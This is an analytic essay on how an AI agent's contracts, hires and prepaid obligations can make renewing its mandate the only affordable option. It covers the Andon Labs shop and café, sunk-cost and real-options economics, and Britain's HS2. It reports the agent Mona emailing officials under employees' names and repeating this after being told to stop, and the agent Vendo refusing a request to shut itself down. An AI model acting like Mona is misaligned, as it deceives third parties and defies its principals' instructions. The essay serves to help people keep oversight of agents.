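# How an AI agent's commitments can make renewing its mandate the only affordable choice

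## What a renewal is meant to do

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. It acts for a person or organization, called its *principal*. Some principals now give agents work that lasts for months. They can hand over the task with no end date, or they can grant a *mandate*, which is authority to pursue a stated task for a limited period. A mandate comes with a *check-in*, a date or event at which the principal reviews the work and then renews the mandate, changes it or lets it *lapse*, which ends the agent's authority. For instance, a company might let an agent run its purchasing until the end of March and decide in the last week of March whether it should continue in April.

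The argument for a limited term is that the mandate ends if the principal does nothing. Suppose the company told its agent to cut purchasing costs, and the agent did so by switching to suppliers who deliver late. Under an open-ended arrangement, somebody has to notice the problem, judge it serious enough to act on and give an order, and the agent has to obey. If the mandate runs only to the end of March, the company can let it expire. It doesn't have to work out what the right goal would have been or convince anyone that the agent was at fault. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's rules for its models relies on the same default.

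A lapse also depends less on the agent's obedience than an order to stop does. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trip up Vendo, an agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. One of them asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Refusing may well have been right, since another tester had just sent Vendo a forged letter on hotel letterhead, and an agent that shuts down for anyone who asks is not much use. But this makes an order to stop depend on the agent's judgment about who is giving it. That judgment matters much less if the agent's card and passwords expire on a set date.

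One drawback of expiry is that good work stops too if the principal forgets the check-in, and an expiry date achieves nothing unless the card and passwords actually stop working. The more serious problem is that letting a mandate lapse corrects a mistake only when doing so causes little loss. If the purchasing agent signed a two-year supply contract in February and its mandate ends in March, the invoices will keep coming.

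It also matters what lapses. The agent's *permission to act* can end while everything else stays in place, so the same agent could start again tomorrow if the principal restored its access. The principal can replace *the agent* with another model or a human manager, who takes over the same contracts, staff and plans. Or *the project* itself can end. The costs differ a good deal. A company that replaces a shop's manager keeps the lease and goes on using the premises, but if it closes the shop, it has to pay rent on an empty room or pay to end the lease. A principal who is unhappy with an agent may therefore be free to dismiss it but not to abandon what it started.

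### Formal and real authority

At a check-in, the principal has the right to refuse renewal, but it may not control the outcome. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control of the decision. According to Park's summary in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative.

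Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applied the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though a manager still signs off on every decision. The same can happen at a check-in. The agent has probably written the progress report, chosen the figures in it and dealt with the suppliers, and a principal who knows the work only through that report will find it hard to disagree.

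In principle, better information would solve that problem. But an agent that acts as well as advises can also shift real authority by changing what each option costs. A principal could have a complete and honest account of a failing project and still find that refusing renewal is the worse choice. Park's experiments concern recommendations and do not test this. Park does observe that older theories of delegation assume the organization can always revise the limits it has set, and worries that an outside vendor now sets some of those limits. Commitments challenge the same assumption in a different way, because the organization can still revise the limits but has to pay to do so.

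### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 the startup Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of two real businesses, and press reports make it possible to trace who committed whom to what. Two Swedish school friends, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, founded the company in 2023. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, its main business is testing AI models for the leading laboratories before release. (An Axios report calls it an arm of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Sources describes a separate startup with backing from the investor Y Combinator, which also runs vending machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI.)

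The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10 on Union Street in San Francisco. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the two founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit. Rent for the full lease comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget. So humans made the largest known commitment, before the agent had done anything. A shop employee, Felix Johnson, told Axios that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for the three years.

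Luna made most of the smaller commitments. It found contractors and painters, advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired three workers, offering Johnson $24 an hour and the two others $22, without health benefits. It also negotiated with local artists over which works the shop would show and on what terms. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name from the shop's thirteenth day, mentions consignment deals, a new book club, and orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand. Luna turned to "the Board" for things like a broken checkout tool. This is the agent's own account of its independence, so it deserves some caution, but the artists and staff describe the same arrangement. Luna also made a public promise, predicting a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed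 by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer, so it guarantees their pay and owes them whatever else an employer owes. When the agent, Luna, chose to hire someone, the company took on the obligation. The same goes for supplier contracts and consignment deals, since an AI agent cannot be a party to a contract.

The shop did badly from the start. By late April it had lost $13,000 and had just closed for three days because Luna had mixed up the staff schedule. It still had not made a profit by August. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money, though its staff were content.

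The first dismissal also came in August. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that one employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy was no longer in its memory. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, and the employee stayed on. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, credited Luna with more of the final step, but also thought that the humans had led it to the decision. Luna then quickly suggested a replacement, a candidate who had missed the first interview.

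Andon Labs had formal authority over that job throughout. For months it left the real authority with Luna, then took it back by deciding which question to ask and when. The episode also shows how an arrangement can continue by default. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, yet the humans who could have stepped in also let the matter continue for months.

The Stockholm café followed the same pattern, though the agent arranged more of the contracts. Andon Labs signed the lease and handed it, with some starting capital, to an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts, permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and accounts with wholesalers for daily bread and pastries, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona also hired two baristas, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The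 company kept a veto. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told the news agency AFP that the team would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

Some of Mona's deals created debts to customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a customer who paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a coffee, and a startup that paid $317 to put its name on a pastry for three months. The café gets the money immediately but owes the coffee later, so closing early would mean refunds or annoyed customers. Mona also emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it sent another email under a different colleague's name. An official reading those emails would have believed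 that a person at the company was responsible for them.

Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a screen in the café showed its stake had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 since March 15, a loss of 93.8 percent in under three months. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, and the café opened only in mid-April, so the loss makes its operation look worse than it was. The setup money was gone whether or not the café stayed open, so the relevant facts for deciding its future were the 18,486 kronor left, its sales prospects, and what it owed its landlord, staff, suppliers and customers.

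By then Andon Labs had switched the model running Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT 5.5. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, believed the company wanted to compare how the two managed a business. He found the earlier Mona easygoing, while the new one counted stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. In the sense used above, the principal had replaced the agent. The café stayed open with the same name, premises and barista. Andon Labs could evidently replace the agent without closing the business, but it was still bound by the lease and still had to pay the wages.

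Press accounts do not show that either business trapped its owner. They mention no fixed check-ins, and no occasion on which Andon Labs wanted to close the shop or the café and found the cost too high. The company also has reasons other than profit to continue. Its founders said they did not expect the shop to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026), which drew on a report in Business Insider, and the company describes the café as a controlled environment for bringing out the failures of AI agents, not as a commercial venture. Andon Labs may be content to pay for a shop that loses money but produces a stream of instructive mistakes and press coverage. The two businesses do show that, within weeks, an agent with a payment card and an email account can accumulate staff, suppliers, permits, prepaid orders and public promises, all of which bind the principal.

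### Compulsory renewal

An ordinary profit-seeking owner might reach a check-in with many more such obligations. A renewal is *compulsory* when stopping would leave the principal so much worse off than continuing that no plausible bad result would justify refusing. The renewal threshold, the lowest expected benefit at which renewing still beats stopping, is then lower than any benefit the check-in could reasonably reveal. The principal still has the formal right to refuse, but it renews even when the report shows that the work is going badly.

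An expensive exit does not by itself make a renewal compulsory. A company that would pay $10,000 to leave a contract if the agent's results were poor still has a real choice. Compulsory renewal also differs from renewal based on a misleading report, because a misled principal would change its decision if it knew the truth, while a principal compelled to renew would not. An agent can create this situation without wanting to stay in place. It may have signed every contract for a sensible reason, at a good price, to do the task it was given.

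## How commitments change the decision to renew

At a check-in the principal compares two futures. If it renews and the agent finishes the work, the principal gets the expected benefit, B, and pays the remaining cost, R, so continuing is worth B − R. If it stops, it gets the *fallback value*, F, which is the value of the best alternative without this agent, after the cost of switching to it. It also bears the *exit cost*, X, which is whatever it must pay or lose because the work stops, such as contract penalties, severance pay or lost reputation. Stopping is worth F − X. Renewing is at least as good as stopping when

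B − R ≥ F − X, which is the same as B ≥ R − X + F.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the renewal threshold.

The threshold does not include money already spent, S. Counted from its start, the project yields B − R − S if the principal finishes it and F − X − S if the principal stops. S is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison, which is why economists call *sunk costs* irrelevant to the decision. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, reach the same result in a model with two stages of investment. An investor who remembers the original forecast should complete the project whenever completing it costs no more than the project is worth, whatever the first stage cost. The investor in their model can stop at no cost and has no fallback, so X and F are both zero and the threshold is R.

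Some future payments don't affect the decision either. Suppose Andon Market is one year into its three-year lease and the landlord will neither release Andon Labs nor accept another tenant. Andon Labs then owes the remaining $180,000 whether the shop stays open or closes. The sum is part of both R and X, so it cancels, as if the company had already paid it. If the company could leave by paying six months' rent, X would be only $45,000 and the threshold would be $135,000 higher.

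An agent's commitments can lower the threshold by reducing R, raising X or reducing F. Any of these is easy to mistake for the pull of sunk costs. In "The Psychology of Sunk Cost" (1985), Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get many plants under construction before opponents noticed. With a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, the executive reasoned, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this kind of reasoning irrational, and they are right that money already spent on concrete is no reason to continue. But finishing a half-built plant also costs less than building a new one, and taking it down costs money, so the executive's plan could have worked even on people who ignored sunk costs completely.

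### A project in four payments

Suppose a company asks an agent to start selling its products in a new country. The project costs 100, in four payments of 25, and has an expected payoff of 110 (all figures are in thousands of dollars). The company has no other use for the opportunity, so F is 0. It makes the first payment in January and holds a check-in before each later payment, at the end of March, June and September. Demand turns out to be weak, and the expected payoff falls to 70 at the first check-in, 45 at the second and 10 at the third. Meanwhile the agent signs contracts and hires people, and the cost of leaving grows from 10 to 20 to 30.

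| Check-in | Spent so far | B | R | X | Threshold | Continuing is worth | Stopping is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 25 | 70 | 75 | 10 | 65 | −5 | −10 |
| June | 50 | 45 | 50 | 20 | 30 | −5 | −20 |
| September | 75 | 10 | 25 | 30 | −5 | −15 | −30 |

The company is right to renew every time, but it ends up paying 100 for something worth 10, a loss of 90. Stopping in March would have cost it 35, the 25 already spent plus the exit cost of 10. With no exit costs, the March threshold would have been 75, and the company would have stopped and lost 25.

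By September the company should renew even if the result turns out to be worthless, because finishing costs 25 and leaving costs 30, which puts the threshold below zero. In March, any forecast under 65 would still have been a reason to stop.

Only part of the gap between 25 and 90 can fairly be blamed on the exit costs. Given what the company knew in March, renewing meant an expected total loss of 30, only 5 more than a free exit. The other 60 came from the payoff later falling from 70 to 10, when it could have risen instead. The exit costs kept the company in the project while the payoff fell.

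This assumes that the forecasts were honest guesses, as likely to be too low as too high. A forecast that drops from 110 to 70 to 45 may just be bad, and a principal who suspects this should correct B before comparing it with the threshold. If the company had marked the June figure down from 45 to 25, below the threshold of 30, it would have stopped with a loss of 70.

Now suppose that in September a local distributor offers to sell the company's products, an offer worth 20. The threshold rises to 25 − 30 + 20 = 15, above the expected payoff of 10, so the company should stop. Stopping is now worth −10 and continuing −15. The fallback saves the company only 5, because it can no longer avoid most of the loss. But the decision depends on the forecast again, since an expected payoff of 20 would justify continuing and 10 does not.

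### The option to abandon

In practice the company renews only until the next check-in and can stop then, whereas the rule so far treats renewal as a decision to finish. The right to stop has a value of its own, and finance textbooks call it an *abandonment option*. *Identifying Real Options* defines it as the right to sell a project's remaining cash flows for a salvage value, and compares it to an American put, a contract that lets its holder sell an asset at a fixed price at any time up to a set date. Myers and Majd (1983), in *Calculating abandonment value using option pricing theory*, applied the mathematics of such contracts to the decision to abandon a project.

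In the four-payment project, the option to abandon can make renewal worthwhile even when a promise to finish is not. Suppose it is March and leaving is free. The expected payoff is 70 and the remaining cost is 75, so the simple rule favours stopping. But if the company pays 25 to continue until June, it will learn whether the payoff is 120 or 20, which are equally likely. If the payoff is 120, the company pays the last 50 and gains 70, before counting the 25. If it is 20, the company stops. The average gain is 35, so renewing until June is worth 10 after subtracting the 25. A promise to finish would be worth −5, so the option to abandon is worth 15.

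If leaving in June costs 20, the bad outcome costs the company 20 and renewing is worth nothing on average. If leaving costs 30, doing so after bad news costs as much as finishing, so the option to leave has no value and renewing is worth −5 again. Exit costs can therefore do harm long before anyone wants to leave, by turning a cheap trial into a commitment to the whole project.

*Valuing an Option to Abandon* gives a larger example, in which Disney takes a share in a time-share property project. The expected cash flows are worth $254 million today, only $4 million more than the investment. Disney may sell its share back to the developer for $150 million at any time in the next five years. The value of the cash flows is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 percent a year, and it shrinks by about 4 percent a year as the project runs down. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the right to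 sell is worth about $7.9 million under the standard option formula, which ignores the chance of selling early. That is nearly twice the gain from the project. The sale price corresponds to F − X. If Disney had to pay a $50 million penalty to sell, it would net $100 million, and the right would be worth about $1.8 million under the same formula.

For the company in the table, the option makes renewing in March and June more attractive, so those renewals were still right. By September there was no later check-in to wait for, so the simple rule is exact. The option weakens one of the comparisons above, because with free exit and enough uncertainty, the company might have been right to continue in March anyway and could have lost more than 25.

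### Why starting and stopping have different thresholds

A project can be worth continuing even though nobody would start it today. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) studies this with a model of a firm whose selling price moves at random. Suppose such a firm costs 100 a year to run, 200 to open and 100 to close, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If prices never changed, the firm should open when yearly revenue is above 110, which covers the running costs and 10 of interest on the opening cost. Once open, it should close only if revenue is below 95, because putting off the closing cost saves 5 a year in interest.

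Dixit showed that uncertainty pushes the two thresholds further apart. The firm waits for more than 110 before it opens, since the price might fall again, and it stays open at somewhat less than 95, since the price might recover and reopening would mean paying the 200 again. Between the thresholds, a firm stays as it is, so two firms with identical prospects can differ, one open and the other closed, because they started that way. Economists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*, and in Dixit's numerical results it was significant even when the sunk costs were small. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) lists costs that produce it, including market research, advertising and hiring when a firm enters a market and severance pay when it leaves.

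The right question at a check-in is what to do from the present situation, not whether we would start this today. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay that defends some apparent cases of the fallacy, quotes the suggestion to pretend now and then that you have just been teleported into your present situation. A manager teleported into the company in September would find 25 left to pay, a payoff of 10 and an exit bill of 30. That manager would also renew, despite having spent nothing on the project.

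Dixit's result also supports patience with an agent through a bad quarter if the trouble may pass, but it doesn't apply to every kind of work. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may do best to drop one quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Stopping can be better than continuing at an expected profit only if the stopped project still has value, for example because the firm can resume it later. This value belongs in F in the renewal rule. A principal that can let a mandate lapse in April and resume the work in September has less reason to renew during a bad spell.

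### When past spending deserves attention

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to take past spending into account, because that spending carries information, affects reputation or uses up limited money and time. Past spending can therefore change B, R, X or F, but it still does not belong in the inequality as a separate term.

Past spending can affect the decision to renew through the information it produces. Suppose an agent is looking for a fault in one of four machines, and each inspection costs 10. At the start it can expect to spend 25. If three inspections find nothing, the fault must be in the remaining machine, and 10 more will find it. The money already spent is a good reason to go on because it has reduced R from 25 to 10. It would be no reason to go on if every attempt had the same chance of success, like rolling a die until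 a six comes up. McAfee and colleagues regard that as a rather special case. Past spending can also count against a project, because if the job may be impossible, a long run of failures makes it more likely that it is.

A large loss may also mean that returns vary a lot, and the option to continue is worth more when they do. McAfee and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why American utilities were so slow to close unprofitable nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s. Energy prices swung widely, and restarting a closed plant was extremely expensive. The utilities may also just have been stubborn. Anyone who has lost a lot of money can make the same argument, so a principal should ask for separate evidence that a recovery is possible.

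Limited money reduces the value of the fallback, F. A company that has spent 75 of its 100 can't start a different project that costs 60, however good it is, so F is lower than it was in January. Limited time has a similar effect, because a replacement has fewer months to earn back its setup cost.

It matters whose reputation is at stake. Partners invest more in a joint project if they trust the others to finish it, so a company that quits may find it harder to get partners in future. That loss is part of X. But McAfee and colleagues also point out that people may keep investing to hide a bad choice and look more talented. Doody defends something close to this in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. By Doody's definition, people honour sunk costs when they choose one option but would have chosen another had they not sunk the costs, all else being equal. Doody argues that this can be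 reasonable, because people depend on one another and so have good reason to want a plausible and flattering story about their past decisions. That may well be true of someone who has an opera ticket but doesn't want to go out. But when a manager renews an agent's mandate to preserve such a story, the manager gets the benefit and the company pays for the renewal.

Baliga and Ely argue that forgetting can also affect the decision. A reviewer may have all the invoices for a project but no record of why it seemed like a good idea. The reviewer can then infer from high spending that the original forecast was optimistic enough to justify it, which favours continuing. The reviewer may also infer that later costs will be high, which favours stopping, so the effect can go either way. They point out that organizations forget too, when managers leave and their successors inherit projects without the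 information behind them.

I think this defence is weak when an agent did the spending. If the agent could place orders without approval, as Luna could at Andon Market, the invoices show what the agent believed, and the agent's judgment is part of what the principal is reviewing. Writing down the forecast when the mandate begins is also an easy remedy. And information can't explain all the attention that people pay to sunk costs. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) notes that researchers have found the sunk-cost effect even when the extra cost arose by chance after the original decision, so that its size revealed nothing about what the decision-maker had known.

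The principal may also be unable to compare the options on one scale. A company may not know how to weigh a modest profit against better relations with local suppliers. According to a summary by the business school IESE, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie suggest that people with such incomplete preferences can rationally stick with an earlier choice to stay consistent. That seems right for close calls, but it gives no reason to continue when the principal can see that stopping is better.

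### Progress or a more expensive exit

A falling threshold can be good or bad for the company. In the March figures without exit costs, the threshold was 75 and the expected payoff was 70. If the agent finds a way to finish the work for 30 less, the threshold drops to 45 and continuing is worth 25. If the agent instead signs contracts with penalties of 30, the threshold also drops to 45, but continuing is still worth −5 and stopping is now worth −30. The company should renew in both cases, but it is better off only if the agent has made the work cheaper to finish.

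The principal can tell them apart by repeating the comparison with X set to zero. If B is at least R + F, the project is worth renewing on its merits. If B is lower than that but still above the renewal threshold, the principal is renewing only because leaving is expensive. The company in the table was in that position at every check-in, with expected payoffs of 70, 45 and 10 against remaining costs of 75, 50 and 25. Its threshold fell by 70 between March and September, and 50 of that came from paying for the work. This looks like progress, but the payoff shrank at least as fast as the remaining cost, so the value of continuing fell from −5 to −15.

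This check can miss a lost fallback. Suppose R is 25 and B is 30, and the company turned down a distributor's offer worth 20 during the summer because the agent seemed to be handling sales well. The project now passes, since 30 is more than 25. If the offer were still available, the project would fail, since R + F would be 45, which is more than 30. So the principal should also run the comparison with the fallback it had when the mandate began, and find out why that fallback disappeared, since the agent may not have caused the loss. For example, the distributor may have gone bankrupt for unrelated reasons.

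A single commitment can also lower the cost of renewing and raise the cost of leaving at the same time. Suppose the agent gets a discount of 15 by accepting a penalty of 10 for leaving early. The threshold for renewing falls by 25, of which 15 is a real saving that the company gets only if it stays. The contract saves the company money on average as long as the chance of leaving is below 60 percent.

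## Half-finished projects

Many projects return nothing until they are complete. A bridge built halfway across a river carries no traffic, and its steel is worth only its scrap value. *Now Or Never*, a paper on valuing such investments, models the extreme case, in which a firm that abandons the work recovers none of its spending and the whole payoff arrives when the remaining cost reaches zero.

Each payment on a half-finished project reduces R, the remaining cost, without changing B, the expected benefit. Suppose a project costs 100 and yields a benefit of 110 on completion, and stopping is free. At the start, the project stops being worthwhile if the benefit falls by more than 10. Once the company has spent 50, the benefit can fall by 60 before finishing stops being worthwhile. Once it has spent 90, finishing is still worthwhile even if the benefit falls from 110 to 11.

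Rising costs can keep a project going in the same way. Suppose the benefit stays at 110, but each time the company spends another 50, it learns that finishing will take 100 more. Since 110 is more than 100, it should continue each time. It could spend 500 this way without making a wrong decision, as long as it had good reason to believe each new estimate. After two or three such surprises, it no longer has good reason to, so it should add the usual overrun to R before comparing R with the benefit.

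### Finishing one part at a time

The value of an unfinished project depends partly on the order of work. Suppose an agent is installing new stock-control software in four warehouses. Each warehouse needs four steps costing $5,000 each, and the software is worth $30,000 to the company in each warehouse where it runs. The agent spends $20,000 a quarter. It can either finish one warehouse per quarter or do one step in all four warehouses each quarter, in which case the software won't run in any of them until December.

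The spending is identical, and so is R at every check-in. But if the agent finishes one warehouse at a time, the company keeps the finished ones whether it renews or not, so B includes only the unfinished warehouses. The table shows how much the software must be worth per warehouse for renewing to make sense, assuming stopping is free.

| Check-in after | R | Usable if work stops: all at once | Usable if work stops: one at a time | Value needed: all at once | Value needed: one at a time |
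|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 60 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Second quarter | 40 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Third quarter | 20 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose the company learns after the second quarter that the software is worth only 12 per warehouse. If the agent has been working on every warehouse at once, the company should pay the other 40 to get 48, and it loses 32 overall. If the agent has finished two warehouses instead, the company should stop, and it loses 16. The first working warehouse might also have revealed the problem a quarter earlier, when stopping would have limited the loss to 8.

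Working on one warehouse at a time may cost more, because the agent has to bring the same contractors back four times. If it adds 10 percent to the cost, the company earns 8 less when everything goes well and loses 12 less when the bad news arrives at midyear. Ignoring the value of having some warehouses running early, this order is then better only if the chance of that news is above 40 percent.

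Some work can't be divided this way, and some is worse half done than not started. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, the company has to run both databases until someone completes the move or reverses it. By contrast, a manual with 60 of its 100 pages translated is useful to people who need those pages. An agent told to finish by December has no particular reason to care whether its unfinished work would be usable, because any sequence that meets the deadline satisfies the instruction. If it can run several copies of itself, starting every part at once may be the obvious plan.

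### Commitment before construction

In a 2013 newspaper column about San Francisco's Transbay Terminal, then about $300 million over budget, Willie Brown, a former mayor of the city, called the first budget of a public project a down payment and said that nothing would win approval if people knew the real cost. The idea was to "start digging a hole and make it so big, there's no alternative" to finding the money to fill it (quoted in A Plebe's Site, *An Example*, 2013, and in City Journal). The tactic requires a low estimate to get the project started and then a site that is useless, or worse, until somebody pays for the rest. Brown's remark is good evidence that an experienced politician regarded the tactic as normal, but it isn't evidence of how often the tactic works.

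Governments can also commit themselves to a project well before construction starts. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines two Dutch railways: the Betuweroute, a freight line from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany, and HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed route to Brussels and Paris. The government formally decided to build both lines in 1996. Cantarelli and colleagues place the real decision in 1992, when the government began a planning procedure that, in their view, it could no longer withdraw from. It had put the freight line into its national transport plan before anyone studied the alternatives, and it never fully considered carrying more freight by inland waterway.

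The apparent overrun depends heavily on the date of the estimate. The freight line cost 12.7 percent more than its 1996 estimate and 64.6 percent more than its 1992 estimate. The high-speed line cost 110 percent more than its 1996 estimate and 404 percent more than its 1992 estimate. The freight line's estimate had therefore risen by almost half before the formal decision, and the high-speed line's had more than doubled, yet both projects went ahead.

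This evidence about half-finished work is weaker than it may seem, because in 1992 the government had built nothing and R had hardly fallen. Its commitment came from agreements with other countries, neglected alternatives and ministers' fear of losing credibility, which affect X and F. Cantarelli and colleagues write that withdrawal was still possible before construction began, so their "point of no return" must be political. They also treat an official's need to justify a project as a sign of lock-in, although good projects need justifying too. The freight line's financing is closer to the problem here. The government had counted on private money, and by the time it found that none was coming, the project was too far along to abandon.

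### What Britain could and could not cancel

The plan for Britain's High Speed Two railway (HS2) was a Y-shaped network joining London to Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds. In October 2023 the government cancelled Phase 2, the parts beyond Birmingham, and continued with Phase 1, from London to Birmingham (Department for Transport, *Continuing investment in HS2 Phase 1*, 2023).

Phase 2 of the HS2 railway was relatively easy to stop. Construction Enquirer's *HS2 to spend £100m shutting sites where work never started* (2024) quotes the government's auditors as finding that no substantive construction had begun. HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company in charge of the railway, had drilled boreholes, moved gas pipes and spent £592 million on land and property. According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), spending on Phase 2 reached £2.6 billion, but restoring the land should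 now cost less than £40 million. The government can also sell land it no longer needs. Most of the loss was therefore money already spent, which was no reason to continue.

Phase 2 of HS2 was easier to cancel because Phase 1 could run without it, though the two were not completely separate. Before the cancellation, HS2 Ltd had ordered trains to run in 400-metre pairs. These trains will now continue north of Birmingham on the existing railway, where the stations are too short for a pair, and a single train has fewer seats than the trains already running there. The government expects to decide by 2028 what to do about this.

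In March 2025 HS2 Ltd's new chief executive, Mark Wild, concluded that construction of Phase 1 had started too soon and that the contracts had not produced the expected performance. That June the government published Stewart (2025), *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, an inquiry into how it had managed the railway. According to CiTTi Magazine, the inquiry criticized poor cost control, weak incentives for suppliers and a lack of scrutiny by ministers. By then Phase 1 was £37 billion over plan, while about £2 billion had been lost on the cancelled Phase 2 works.

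In *HS2 cancellation cost advice*, Wild (2026) estimated that finishing the railway would cost another £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion (R), and that cancelling it and making the sites safe would cost £33 billion to £58 billion (X). If the fallback is worth nothing, the renewal threshold is R − X, which is between minus £11 billion and £29 billion. Someone deciding whether to start the same railway would need benefits worth about £90 billion or more.

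The exit cost is high because HS2 Ltd has bored tunnels and begun 45 viaducts and 132 bridges. Wild's estimate covers capping tunnels, completing some structures to keep them stable, landscaping and settling contractors' claims. It assumes that Parliament would relax the legal duty to restore the land completely. Full restoration would mean demolishing viaducts and filling in tunnels, and could cost more than finishing the railway.

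The government chose to continue. The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026) gives a benefit-cost ratio above 1.5 for finishing the project. It also states that the ratio for starting it in 2020, when construction began, would have been 0.3 to 0.4 if officials had known today's costs. The two ratios are consistent because they apply to different decisions.

The full range of the benefit-cost ratio for finishing was 1.5 to 6.4, up from 1.1 to 1.8 in 2023, although the railway had become more expensive. The ratio rose because officials subtract the avoided cost of cancellation from the cost of finishing before they divide. Suppose the benefits are 30 and the remaining cost is 50. If cancelling costs 30, the ratio is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. If cancelling costs 45, the ratio is 6, although the benefits and the remaining cost are the same. The National Audit Office reports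 that HS2 Ltd's estimate of the cost of cancelling more than quadrupled after 2023, partly because of further construction and partly because the company changed its data and assumptions.

HS2 Ltd, whose own project was at stake, produced the estimate of the exit cost. Wild was open about the uncertainty, called the figures conservative and noted that nobody had cancelled a comparable project. The department reviewed the method and found it reasonable. But HS2 Ltd also added 66 percent for optimism bias, a standard allowance for the tendency to underestimate costs, which favours continuing because it makes cancelling look more expensive. If the allowance applied to the whole sum, removing it would reduce the exit cost to between £20 billion and £35 billion and raise the threshold to between £12 billion and £42 billion. Continuing may well still be right, but a principal should want someone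 other than the builder to estimate the cost of cancelling.

Past construction also limits how far the government can shrink the project. In May 2026 it agreed to run trains at no more than 320 kilometres an hour, which should save between £1 billion and £2.5 billion. HS2 Ltd will still complete the earthworks, bridges and tunnels to the original specification for 360, because that work is already under way.

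### The attraction of being nearly done

People also seem to want to finish things for the sake of finishing them. Arkes and Blumer found that people were more willing to spend the last million of a $10 million research budget than the first. But the people asked about the last million also heard that the project was 90 percent complete, so they could have been responding to the money already spent or to the progress.

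Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, separated the effect of money already spent from the effect of how complete a project was. They asked 582 business students to imagine running a company that was developing a material to hide submarines from sonar. Some read that the company had spent $1 million of its $10 million budget, others that it had spent $5 million or $9 million. Separately, some read that the work was 10, 50 or 90 percent complete. The students' average stated probability of approving the next $1 million was 60 percent when the project was 10 percent complete and 72 percent when it was 90 percent complete. The amount already spent made no significant difference.

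Students who had spent more were more willing to commit everything left in the budget, but they had less left to commit. A second experiment, with 226 students, removed this problem by either keeping the remaining budget the same or not stating a budget. All of these students learned that a competitor had a better product.

| Already spent | 10 percent complete | 90 percent complete |
|---|---|---|
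| $1 million | 40 | 59 |
| $9 million | 39 | 58 |

The figures are the average stated chance, in percent, of approving the next million. Past spending again had no detectable effect, nor did telling students that they had made the original investment themselves. Conlon and Garland suggest that finishing the project had replaced profit as the goal, which they don't regard as any more rational than honouring sunk costs.

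But preferring nearly finished projects is partly sensible attention to R. If a project is 90 percent complete, another million will probably finish it. The students' choices in the left-hand column of the table are harder to defend. A project that is 10 percent complete after $1 million looks likely to need another $9 million, while one that is 10 percent complete after $9 million looks likely to need another $81 million. The students were about equally willing to continue with either, as if only the percentage mattered and not the remaining cost. Half of them had read that $9 million remained in the budget, though, and may have assumed that it would be enough.

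These were students imagining a decision with none of their own money or reputation at stake. Chang and Ho (2004), in *Judgment and Decision Making in Project Continuation*, found that 222 managers with substantial experience of planning and evaluating projects were also more inclined to continue a project the closer it was to completion. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk-cost bias when participants chose whether to make a second investment, which fits the idea that progress, rather than sunk cost, explains some of the older results. Three studies in *The Consequences of Completion* also link nearness to completion with a willingness to conceal bad news about a project.

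A principal who reads "90 percent complete" in an agent's report should ask what the last 10 percent will cost and what the finished work will be worth. Even an accurate percentage may be of little help in estimating either.

### Can another agent finish the work?

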